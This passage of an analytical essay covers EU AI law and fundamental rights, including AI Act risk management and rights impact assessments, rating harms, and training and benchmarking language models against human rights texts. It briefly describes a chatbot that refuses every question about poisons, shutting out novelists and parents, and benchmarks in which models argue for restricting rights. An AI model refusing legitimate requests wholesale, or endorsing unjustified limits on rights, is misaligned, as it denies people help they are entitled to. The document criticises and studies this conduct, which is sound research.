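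The record is therefore mixed. Legislators acted on explanations and on the crudest kinds of inference, but did little about solidarity. There is no sign that they were following the 2020 paper, which was part of a wider debate that also included the Expert Group. Legislators can also delay requirements. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they attributed part of the burden on companies to late technical standards, and they softened the duty to train staff in using AI. A company that built to the original timetable is now about sixteen months ahead of the law.

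### When more of one right means less of another

Unlike the opt-in for personal data, many extra protections disadvantage someone else. A team that protects one right more strongly than the law requires may breach another right that the law protects.

The most common case is testing for bias, which requires data on matters such as disability that the GDPR normally forbids a team to process. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict conditions. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the permission to deployers and to the makers of other AI systems. The legislators justified it by calling the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest".

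The team must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work, restrict access to the personal data, record why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article explicitly places no duty to look for bias on anyone covered by the extension. A company may therefore now do more for equality than the law requires, but legislators had to permit this first.

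The conditions also seem to prevent an independent auditor from repeating the test, because nobody outside the organisation may have access to the sensitive data. Amsterdam's journalists could check Smart Check for bias only because the city supplied figures.

Correcting a bias is different from favouring a group, which the Court of Justice limited in two German cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman with equal qualifications applied for a section manager post in Bremen's parks department. Bremen's law gave the woman priority because women held fewer than half the posts at that level. The Court held that "absolute and unconditional priority" went further than EU law on equal treatment allowed.

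*Marschall* (1997) concerned a male teacher in North Rhine-Westphalia who had applied for promotion. The state's law also preferred equally qualified women, but made an exception if reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. The Court accepted this, provided that every man received an objective assessment of his individual circumstances and that the criteria didn't themselves disadvantage women. It recognised that equally qualified men and women don't necessarily have the same chance of promotion, because employers often prefer men on the basis of stereotypes.

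Both judgments predate the Charter, whose Article 23 now expressly permits advantages for the under-represented sex, but they still matter for software. A program that always ranks the woman first in a tie does what Bremen's law did. To be safe under *Marschall*, the program would have to pass ties to a person who considers both candidates. A team that treats equality as a value to maximise could easily miss this. Reweighting training data to reduce wrong results, as Amsterdam did, is probably easier to defend because it aims at accuracy and gives nobody priority, but reweighting and giving priority aren't always easy to tell apart.

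Filtering raises the same problem for several rights at once. In *Scarlet Extended*, decided in November 2011, the Belgian music rights society SABAM asked a court to order the internet provider Scarlet to block illegal file sharing. Scarlet would have had to monitor all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at its own expense. The Court of Justice held that the right to intellectual property isn't absolute. The order would have seriously infringed Scarlet's freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the Charter protects. It might also have infringed the customers' rights to data protection and to information, because the filter might not have been able to tell illegal files from legal ones.

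A company that filters voluntarily doesn't violate its own freedom to do business, so designers can ignore that part of the ruling, but they still have to consider the customers. Since 2016, EU rules on the open internet have forbidden providers to block traffic on their own initiative, with a few exceptions. These rules protect users, and an internet provider that voluntarily blocked traffic to protect musicians would now be breaking them.

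Legislators faced a similar conflict when they used the Omnibus to ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. If a system isn't meant to produce such material but foreseeably could, its provider needs "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Parliament and Council suggest, among other things, cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. They acknowledge that the bans limit free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but consider the limits proportionate, partly because the ban on non-consensual sexual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

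A design team that adds its own restriction doesn't have to write such a justification, but it would be a good habit. If the team can't say whose freedom the restriction limits and why a milder one wouldn't be enough, it probably hasn't thought about the people affected.

### Ethics washing

Critics have a more basic worry, that companies will talk about going beyond the law to avoid further regulation. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, call this "ethics washing". They describe AI ethics as an "empty vessel" that anyone, including the technology industry, can fill as they like. Most ethics codes don't say how to resolve conflicts between principles, and almost none provides for enforcement. Meanwhile, the industry responds to proposals for binding rules by complaining that regulation stifles innovation.

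The charge of emptiness doesn't fit the Charter well, since no company wrote it. Yeung and colleagues themselves think AI ethics should rest on human rights, which they regard as moral entitlements that people have whether or not the law protects them. Aizenberg and van den Hoven agree. But Yeung and colleagues value human rights partly for the tests, such as proportionality, that courts use to settle conflicts, and they would keep those tests.

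The alternative proposed by Yeung and colleagues would require developers to design systems to respect human rights from the start and to consult the people affected. Developers would also have to test each system before and after release, and keep records good enough to serve as proof. Independent authorities with the power to investigate and punish would inspect all this. Much of the proposal adapts techniques that engineers already use for safety, but Yeung and colleagues admit that it needs a lot of research before it could work for rights.

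Aizenberg and van den Hoven could accept nearly all of this, as they also want public oversight. But an inspector can't fine a company for breaking a rule that no law contains, so the design requirements that go beyond the law have nobody to enforce them.

Some design requirements that go beyond the law can still be made binding. An employer that buys a hiring tool can write them into the contract, and a union can put them into a collective agreement. Under EU consumer law, a trader that advertises its commitment to a code of conduct can be liable for misleading customers if it then breaks a firm, verifiable promise in that code. A promise that a person will review every rejection within ten days might qualify, but "We respect your dignity" is too vague. A simple test for ethics washing is therefore whether the company will state its requirement in a form that someone else could hold it to.

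### Protection that people can take to court

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects to relying on designers' ethics, even when the designers are sincere. In *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020), she contrasts ethics by design with legal protection by design. Under ethics by design, developers or their employers choose which values to build in, and the people affected have to hope that they choose well. Under legal protection by design, a democratic legislature requires certain protections in the technology, and people subject to the system can contest it in court. Her main example is the GDPR's duty of data protection by design. She also argues that a scrupulous company may lose business to a less scrupulous one, whereas a law binds both.

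Hildebrandt is just as wary of software that enforces rules automatically. People can break a legal rule and then explain themselves to a judge, who may decide that the rule didn't apply or that they had a good excuse. People stopped by a technical barrier get no such hearing. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about poisons for safety also refuses crime novelists and worried parents, who have no way to appeal.

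This objection is strong against designs that restrict people, but much weaker against designs that give them more options. If a hiring tool shows applicants how it interpreted their answers and lets them correct it, nobody loses a legal freedom, and the applicants can still sue. Contesting a decision in court also depends on design, because an applicant whose score left no record has little to show a judge. So a team that wants to go beyond the law without evading it could favour features that give people choices or evidence. Where it has to restrict people, it could let them appeal to a human.

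Hildebrandt's point about competition is harder to answer. A bus company that retrains its drivers before automating will have higher costs for several years than a rival that doesn't. Going beyond the law voluntarily can work for a feature that customers like or barely notice, but probably not for one that costs a large share of the payroll.

### The route back into law

Voluntary standards can still change what the law requires. Lane (2022), in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, examined 99 laws, guidelines, company codes and other documents that affect AI, to see whether they make human rights law more certain. Lane found the law itself full of gaps. At the time, no international human rights treaty mentioned AI, and no international court had ruled on it. (The Council of Europe has since adopted a treaty on AI and human rights, which it opened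 for signature in September 2024.)

The uncertainty matters for remedies. Victims need to know when they can claim a violation and where, states need to know how far they must regulate, and companies need to know which standards to follow. Nobody can hold a developer to account without knowing what it is responsible for. Lane concludes that many of the initiatives add clarity and partly make up for the gaps in the law, even when they are framed in terms of ethics rather than rights. But more clarity is "badly needed", especially about the responsibilities of private businesses and about rights other than privacy and data protection.

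A design project can show what is possible in a way that a list of principles can't. Under the proportionality test, a restriction on a right fails if a less restrictive measure would work equally well. When one company shows that it can select staff without analysing applicants' faces, its competitors will find it harder to argue that they need to do so.

Under the European Parliament and Council's explanation of the Omnibus's new ban on sexual images, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. Safeguards that the most careful developers adopt voluntarily can therefore later become part of what the law expects of everyone else. The standard could also stay low if no developer puts much effort into safeguards.

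Lane's finding about rights other than privacy suggests that more design work would help most with those rights. Engineers and regulators have spent years on consent screens and explanations of credit scores, but hardly anyone has tried out a fair timetable for automating a bus fleet. A court or legislature that wanted to require such a timetable would have very little to copy.

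## How the AI Act turns Charter rights into an assessment duty

The AI Act requires companies and public authorities to assess how a system could affect Charter rights before anyone takes them to court over it. The provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, must run a risk management process under Article 9. Some deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Neither duty applies yet. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, the July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

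### Risk management by the provider

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers have long used this idea for brakes and boilers, and Article 9 applies it to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and revise the results as data come in from customers. It should remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and tell deployers about them. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" the provider has set in advance.

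Much of this resembles the work of a design team with a values hierarchy. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could decide that the rates of wrongful rejection for men and women must not differ by more than one percentage point, and redesign the tool if they do. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a company no longer needs its recruiters because of the tool, no change to the software will prevent that, so the provider can leave it out of the analysis.

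Aizenberg and van den Hoven also want teams to be able to conclude that they shouldn't build a system. The closest requirement in Article 9 is that the remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define the word or say who decides. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, providers check their own compliance, so the company that sells the tool also decides whether its risks are acceptable.

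The deployer's assessment relies partly on information from the provider. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. If a provider never tested its tool on people who stammer, it has no results to report for them, and a deployer that relies on the instructions won't learn that the testing is missing.

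### Who has to do a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires public bodies and private organisations that provide public services to do the assessment for all the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the accompanying recital, which gives education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Other private companies need an assessment only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

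A ministry that hires staff with an AI interviewer will therefore have to assess the tool's effects on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain that uses the same product will not. It is hard to see a reason for this difference in the Charter, since applicants can invoke its ban on discrimination (Article 21) against private employers as well as public ones.

The assessment has six parts. The table shows what a bank with a credit-scoring program might write under each.

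| Required content | A bank's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The program scores every online loan application, and staff decide the ones near the cut-off |
| How long and how often | Daily for three years, for about 20,000 applications a year |
| The categories of people it is likely to affect | Applicants, including those whose income has been irregular, and their families |
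| The specific risks of harm to those people | Wrongful refusals after an illness that interrupted someone's income |
| How human oversight will work | Which employees can overrule a score, and how long they have for each file |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Who can suspend the program, and how applicants can complain |

None of the six parts requires the bank to consider whether it needs the program, or whether a less intrusive one would do. The last part covers what happens after harm has occurred, although a careful bank would also describe how it plans to prevent it. The bank doesn't have to consult anyone. The recital says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The Act would have allowed Amsterdam to complete an assessment for Smart Check, its welfare screening model,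 without consulting its Participation Council.

The deployer then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but doesn't need its approval to start using the system. An authority that has allowed urgent use of a system, for example for public security, can exempt the deployer from notifying it. The duty to assess applies to the first use, and in similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed. As with Article 86, national law sets the penalty for a breach.

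### The draft template

The Commission's AI Office published a draft of the assessment form on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of Article 27(1) and uses questions to guide deployers through the required contents. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to it. An explanatory notice, also in draft, covers who must do an assessment, when they must do it, and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

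People disagree about how much a form can achieve. The Commission says it aims to simplify compliance. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for more. It wanted assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does, benchmarks to come from human rights standards, stakeholders to take part throughout, and assessments to include harm to groups and to society. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and warns against treating it as a simple checklist. At an FRA meeting in October 2024, the Turin law professor Alessandro Mantelero also stressed that experts should carry out the assessment (Polytechnic University of Turin, *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI*, 2025).

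The experts are probably right that identifying "specific risks of harm", the most important part of the assessment, takes someone who knows what the rights protect. A bank employee can describe how the bank handles a loan application without that knowledge. But an assessor who thinks of discrimination only as deliberate bias will leave the section on risks almost empty, however good the questions are.

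The Commission invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft. Each participant will apply the form to one of its own systems, which should show whether people understand the questions. The test won't show whether the answers are reliable, because that would require two teams to assess the same system separately. Large differences between their answers would mean that the result depends more on the assessor than on the system.

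### Rating harm to a right

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for measuring them. The most detailed method from inside the Commission is in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers applying to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Mantelero wrote it for the Commission's research department, and it carries a notice that it isn't official EU guidance. It builds on work he began before the Act applied, including *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which set out elements for a model template.

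The note combines ethics review and rights review, which usually happen separately. The EU's traditional ethics review of research doesn't focus specifically on fundamental rights. Mantelero wants reviewers to consider both whether an AI system fits the ethical values of the communities where people will use it and whether it respects the rights of the individuals it affects. For a companion robot for schoolchildren, one of his examples, an ethics reviewer might ask which values the robot passes on and whether the community shares them. A rights reviewer would ask about the children's right to education and their freedom of thought and religion. A robot that passes on the local majority's values could do well in the ethics review but badly in the rights review.

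The note's approach is closer to Aizenberg and van den Hoven's proposal than anything in the AI Act, because it uses moral and legal interpretation side by side. It also covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which the Act exempts. Researchers have no legal duty to follow the note, but under the reviewers' checklist, ethics panels should ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one.

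In the method Rijo (2026) describes in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines the probability of the harm with the number of people exposed to it, and severity combines its gravity with the difficulty of repairing it. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average the ratings across rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority has released free software with four indicators for each right.

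Suppose the bank's 20,000 applicants a year include 600 whose income stopped during a long illness, which EU law can treat as a disability. The program wrongly refuses 90 of them, or 15%, compared with 4% of everyone else. It also collects two years of account transactions from every applicant. The bank might rate the risks like this:

| | Non-discrimination | Personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Wrongful refusal after a long illness | Someone leaks or misuses the account records |
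| Probability | High | Low |
| People within reach | Low (90 a year) | Very high (all 20,000) |
| Gravity | High | High |
| Difficulty of repair | Medium | Very high |
| Overall rating | High | High |

Suppose the bank decides to collect only six months of transactions, and its rating for personal data falls to medium. If it scored the four levels from 1 to 4 and averaged its two ratings, its total risk would drop from 3 to 2.5, even though the program would still wrongly refuse the same 90 people. With separate ratings, the risk of discrimination stays high and the bank still has to deal with it.

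The method has a similar problem within each right, though. Because the number of people counts towards the rating, a bank with fewer applicants who have been ill could get a better rating without treating any of them better. The bank can avoid this by measuring the reach within each affected group, here 90 out of 600. Article 27 gives some support for this, because it requires the deployer to identify the groups first and then the risks to each.

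### How a rating differs from a legal test

A court would first ask whether the program interferes with a right, not how likely it is to cause harm. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the case about screening air passengers, the Court of Justice found an interference with the rights to privacy and data protection whether or not anyone had suffered inconvenience. By the same reasoning, the bank's program interferes with all 20,000 applicants' rights as soon as it collects their transactions. The judges would then ask whether six months of records would work as well as two years. If so, collecting two years is disproportionate, even if good security makes the risk of a leak tiny.

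A rating also has no equivalent of the essence of a right, the core that no aim can override. "Very high" is only the top of a scale, and a deployer can try to lower it to "high". If a benefits agency gives people no way to contest a program's decisions, its assessor might rate the risk to the right to an effective remedy as very high, then lower the rating because the program rarely makes mistakes. By the reasoning in *Schrems I*, the lack of any remedy could compromise the essence of the right, and the program's accuracy would then be irrelevant.

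Ratings are more useful than legal tests for harms that are uncertain and haven't happened yet. In the passenger case, the Court ruled only after the system had been running for years. An engineer can also use ratings to decide what to fix first. Article 27 doesn't require the legal tests, but the bank could get most of the benefit of both methods by first using the tests to decide whether it may use the program for this purpose with these data, and then rating the remaining risks.

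### What the 2026 amendments changed

The first step does appear in a different document, the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires an organisation to do this assessment before it processes personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines it with the fundamental rights impact assessment. The data protection part has a long section on necessity and proportionality, and a place for the opinions of the people whose data the organisation will use.

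The Act originally said that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment. The amended Article 27(4) instead lets a deployer refer to or copy relevant sections of its data protection assessment where they already meet one of the Act's obligations. The form for the fundamental rights assessment has to allow for this.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine digital rights and human rights groups, welcomes legislators' decision to keep the fundamental rights assessment, which industry had pressed them to remove or replace. But the groups fear that deployers will claim their data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest. They point out that most organisations focus on data security in these assessments, and that AI can harm people through automation itself or through data that aren't personal. For instance, an insurer could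 use district averages alone to charge everyone in a poor district more.

According to Rijo, Mantelero's note argues that an assessment in terms of data protection "largely obscures the rationale" where other rights are concerned. The bank in the example could write several pages about encryption and access controls and never mention the 90 people it wrongly refused. The link could also improve some assessments by bringing in proportionality, which is missing from Article 27. Much will depend on whether the authorities reject forms that contain little except cross-references.

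Other amendments affect how many systems need an assessment. A provider can decide that a system with one of the listed uses isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it can't be used for credit scoring. The provider must still register the system in a public database, but EDRi reports that the entry no longer has to include the reasons for the decision or the countries where the provider sells the system. This will make it harder for a refused applicant or a journalist to spot a wrong classification.

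Because of the delay, the duties also mostly won't apply to systems sold before December 2027 unless their design changes. EDRi objects that this rewards providers for selling systems early. A city that buys a benefits system in 2027 could run it until August 2030 before the Act requires an assessment.

### Whether a technical standard can carry a right

Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, including those in Article 9. The presumption doesn't extend to the deployer's assessment, which is in a different part of the Act. Private European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and experts from industry do much of the work.

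In 2021, when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that it would leave value-laden decisions to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. A toy standard can set a minimum size for parts so that children don't choke on them, but dignity has no comparable measurement, and whether a difference in treatment is discrimination often depends on the reason for it. Critics also object that the public has little say in standards and often has to pay to read them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about toy safety standards that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

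A provider without a standard has to invent its own procedure, and a company of ten people is unlikely to employ a human rights lawyer. A risk management standard can require the provider to consider particular groups, write down its reasons and set thresholds before testing, without having to define dignity.

According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. The drafters finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when national standards bodies comment on the text. In February 2026 its revised scope was still awaiting approval. A separate draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had missed the approval it needed.

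Standards bodies don't make the final decision on what a right requires. If harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns", the Act lets the Commission write its own specifications, provided no suitable standard is in place or on its way. The Court of Justice can also interpret harmonised standards, which it has treated as part of EU law since a 2016 case about building materials.

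A standard can probably specify how a provider should look for harm to rights and what records to keep. It can't easily set an acceptable level of harm, because that level differs between a film recommendation and a refusal of benefits. A provider could therefore follow the risk management standard, choose a lenient threshold, and still be presumed to have complied.

### What providers and deployers do now

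The evidence on current practice comes mainly from interviews. A 2020 FRA study, based on more than a hundred interviews in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, found that organisations' assessments before using AI mostly dealt with technical matters and rarely with fundamental rights. FRA (2025) interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in several countries, including Germany and Ireland, and found that many providers and deployers don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically.

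Interviews like these can identify a problem but can't establish how common it is, and organisations that agree to talk to a human rights agency may well be more careful than the rest. The newer interviews ended before the Commission proposed its amendments in November 2025, so they don't show how companies have reacted to the delay. Still, the two studies, five years apart, reached the same main conclusion. The extra sixteen months would help if organisations used them to learn to do assessments, but a company that expects further postponements has little reason to start.

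The authorities that receive the forms may not be ready either. FRA recommends that the EU and its member states give these authorities enough money, staff and technical support. If an authority receives hundreds of forms and has no staff who can examine a credit-scoring program, it can at best check whether a bank answered every question.

### Moral design or legal compliance

Article 9 is closer to moral design than Article 27 is, because it applies while engineers can still change the product and requires them to test it against limits set beforehand. But a provider can comply without meeting anyone the system affects, and the Act gives the provider no reason to ask what those people need. Article 27 is closer to legal compliance, because a deployer fulfils the duty by answering the required questions and notifying the authority. The deployer may then use a system whose risks it has rated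 as very high, unless another law forbids it.

Neither duty requires the company to justify a limit on a right, so neither involves much legal interpretation of the kind a judge would recognise. The hardest decisions, about how severe a harm is and how much of it is acceptable, are moral ones. The Act leaves them largely to the organisations that want to sell or use the system, which don't have to defend their answers to the people affected. Aizenberg and van den Hoven's method at least includes those people in the discussion.

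The Act improves on a voluntary design process by making the organisation put its answers in writing. Under Article 27, a public authority running a high-risk system comparable to SyRI would have to produce the kind of assessment the Dutch State lacked for its SyRI projects, and the assessment would have to cover more than data protection. If the bank's form lists wrongful refusals after illness as a known risk and the bank does nothing about them, the form could be strong evidence for a refused applicant. But Article 27 gives applicants no right to see the form, so they would first have to persuade a court or regulator to obtain it.

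## Language models trained on or tested against human rights documents

Some developers use a written list of values directly in training a language model. A team using a values hierarchy turns each value into requirements before engineers build anything. Developers of a language model can skip that step and have the model infer what a value requires in each answer.

### How a list of values enters a model

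Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its list of principles a "constitution". *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model drafts an answer, critiques it against an excerpt from the constitution and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model grades answers by how well they fit the constitution, and further training makes highly graded answers more likely.

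Suppose a user asks how to find a former partner's new address. The first draft might list search tools. If the excerpt is about privacy, the critique should point out that the former partner may not want to be found, and the revision might suggest a lawyer who can deliver documents. After training on many such examples, the model tends to give answers like the revision straight away.

In the older method, people compared answers and the model learned from their choices, so its values were implicit in thousands of individual preferences. When a model is trained with a constitution instead, outsiders can read and dispute the text.

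Many of the short instructions in Anthropic's 2023 constitution began "please choose the response that is" and then named a quality. This form suits values, which a response can respect to a greater or lesser degree. It suits rights less well, because the model has to choose one response even if both violate somebody's privacy.

### From the Universal Declaration to a list of considerations

The 2023 text drew on most of Articles 1 to 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as well as Apple's terms of service and a set of chatbot rules from DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told VentureBeat that principles such as those in the Declaration "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way". The Charter's drafting was at least as participatory, but broad agreement favours the Declaration for a product used worldwide.

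In January 2026, Anthropic replaced this text with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which generally favors good judgment over strict rules and gives reasons for the rules it keeps. According to Enterprise AI World, Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and rank possible responses.

The new constitution has a few absolute prohibitions, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In other cases, Claude has to weigh values that may conflict, including privacy, equal treatment, political freedom and the rule of law. The weight of a possible harm depends on factors including its probability, severity and reversibility, and how many people it affects. Mantelero's method for rating risks to rights uses almost the same factors, and the two approaches differ from a court's proportionality test in the same way.

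*In Claude We Trust?*, by the legal scholar Yuval Shany, objects that the 2026 constitution never uses the term "human rights". Shany accepts that some of the constitution's values overlap with rights but finds other rights missing, such as liberty and freedom of religion. The list of values to weigh also has nothing on work, health care or social security, and its nearest entry is the protection of vulnerable groups.

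It isn't clear how much the omission matters in practice. A language model's earlier training data includes a lot of text about human rights, so the model may apply those rights even where the term is missing. To find out, researchers would have to train a separate copy of the same model on each text and compare the answers.

Beltoft and colleagues have a different complaint. The 2023 text took its authority from recognised sources, while the new one relies on its own arguments, and they consider the new text illegitimate because it has lost part of its connection to the people who use Claude. They have a point about authority, but a user who disagrees can answer an argument more easily than an appeal to the Declaration.

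Shany's case for naming human rights explicitly draws on a dispute from March 2026, when the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Shany argues that rights written into the model would protect people better than a contract between a company and a government. This seems too hopeful, because Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

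### A constitution that Danes could amend

Beltoft and colleagues, who work at the University of Southern Denmark, would have citizens help to write the constitution of a publicly run national model. Citizens would propose provisions and challenge existing ones, and a committee would decide. The committee would give each provision one of three labels:

- *Settled* provisions are those on which discussion has produced agreement.
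- *Contested* provisions are those on which groups still disagree about values after an informed discussion. The minority's version goes into the document beside the main one, with equal standing, much like a dissenting opinion in a constitutional court.
- *Underdetermined* provisions deliberately leave a matter open until the model is in use, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict.

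Provisions grounded in human rights count as settled from the start. That is reasonable for the rights themselves but not for their application. Danes may all accept that dignity is inviolable and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell patients that they are dying. The committee could label the right as settled and the rule about terminal diagnoses as contested.

Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation to test whether people with bad intentions could take over the process. The simulation had 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them citizens drawn by lot and half the model's developers. A run passed if at most 10% of the adopted provisions were harmful, and the process counted as robust if at least 95% of runs passed. It remained robust when up to 55% of the citizens were bad actors who proposed harmful provisions, and when up to 80% were bad actors who only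 overloaded the committee with false claims of disagreement. The limit was 65% when the two attacks were mixed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. In the simulation, honest members vote for a harmful proposal 15% of the time and bad actors 95% of the time. At those rates, a citizens-only committee would give the average harmful proposal half its votes once about 44% of its members were bad actors. When at least three-quarters of citizens were bad actors using both attacks, almost everything a citizens-only committee adopted was harmful. A committee with three-quarters developers adopted almost nothing harmful, but the developers can outvote the citizens on everything, which makes the citizens' participation close to token. The simulation can't show whether real developers would deserve that trust. Beltoft and colleagues also haven't trained a model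 on such a constitution.

In their suggestions for a first Danish draft, the Charter is a source of values, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and a survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked their values. It is also law and, together with the GDPR and the AI Act, sets a minimum that the constitution has to respect.

Rules that record what citizens want need different drafting from rules that state the law. Citizens can ask for more privacy than the law gives. But if the drafters include Article 8 of the Charter, on data protection, as law, they also need its exceptions and the judgments on it, or the model may treat lawful uses of data as violations. Beltoft and colleagues take data protection and the ban on eugenic practices as their examples from the Charter. They take none from its solidarity title, although the Danes in the survey put the welfare society first.

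### Testing whether models accept limits on rights

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. For each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration, they included a minor and a severe restriction, each set in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios from English into seven other languages and asked eleven models whether the government's action was acceptable. Another model rated each written answer from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement).

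The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. Property and freedom of movement were exceptions. The study classes both as civil and political rights, but they were among the rights that models were most willing to limit. The models were least willing to limit freedom from torture and the presumption of innocence. They also accepted minor restrictions more often than severe ones, and most became more willing to accept severe restrictions after a natural disaster. Neither tendency is a fault in itself, since a court would probably do the same.

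The effect of language is harder to excuse, because a right doesn't change when somebody translates the question. Most models were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Machine translation may explain some of these differences. In a published sample about a hurricane, people lose political power instead of electricity in the Chinese text, and surveillance causes crime instead of deterring it in the Romanian text.

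Instructions had an even larger effect. Samway and colleagues told the models to argue as defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least in English but shifted more in other languages. Companies that build products on someone else's model write such instructions themselves, so a constitution may affect the model's answers less than the few lines a company adds.

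The study tested an older generation of models, including GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, between June and October 2025. Newer models may well behave differently. There is also no agreed right answer to compare the models with. Four graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios, and their individual average ratings ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

### Testing whether answers violate rights

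In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) judge whether language models' answers agree with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two of them wrote 1,124 provocative questions covering all 30 articles and labelled four models' answers as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. ChatGPT 5.1 gave misaligned answers to 11% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 36% and Grok 4.1 to 42%. Fanar 2, a Qatari model, gave misaligned answers to 10%, but another 12.5% of its responses were refusals, evasions or otherwise impossible to assess. The models mostly argued for restricting rights on grounds such as efficiency or public safety, and seldom rejected a right openly. A filter for offensive language won't catch such arguments.

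In an earlier study, *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested the opinions of five models using the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Three models then judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration or of the Asian, Arab and African human rights documents.

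Under the Declaration, violations ranged from 11.9% of answers for GPT-4 to 15.6% for BLOOM, the model whose answers were least Western. Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models more culturally diverse may also make them repeat more discriminatory beliefs. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-3.5, one of the most Western models, had nearly the same violation rate (13.9%) as the much less Western Qwen (14.0%). All five models are also now several generations old.

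The three studies treat limits on rights very differently.

| Study | What it measures | Can a limit be justified? | Are some rights absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samway and colleagues | How acceptable a model finds a restriction | Yes, a model can accept it with conditions | No separate treatment |
| Raad and colleagues | Whether an answer conflicts with an article | Seldom; appeals to security or efficiency tend to count against the model | Yes, the bans on slavery and torture |
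| Zhou and colleagues | Whether an opinion conflicts with an article | No, any conflict counts | No separate treatment |

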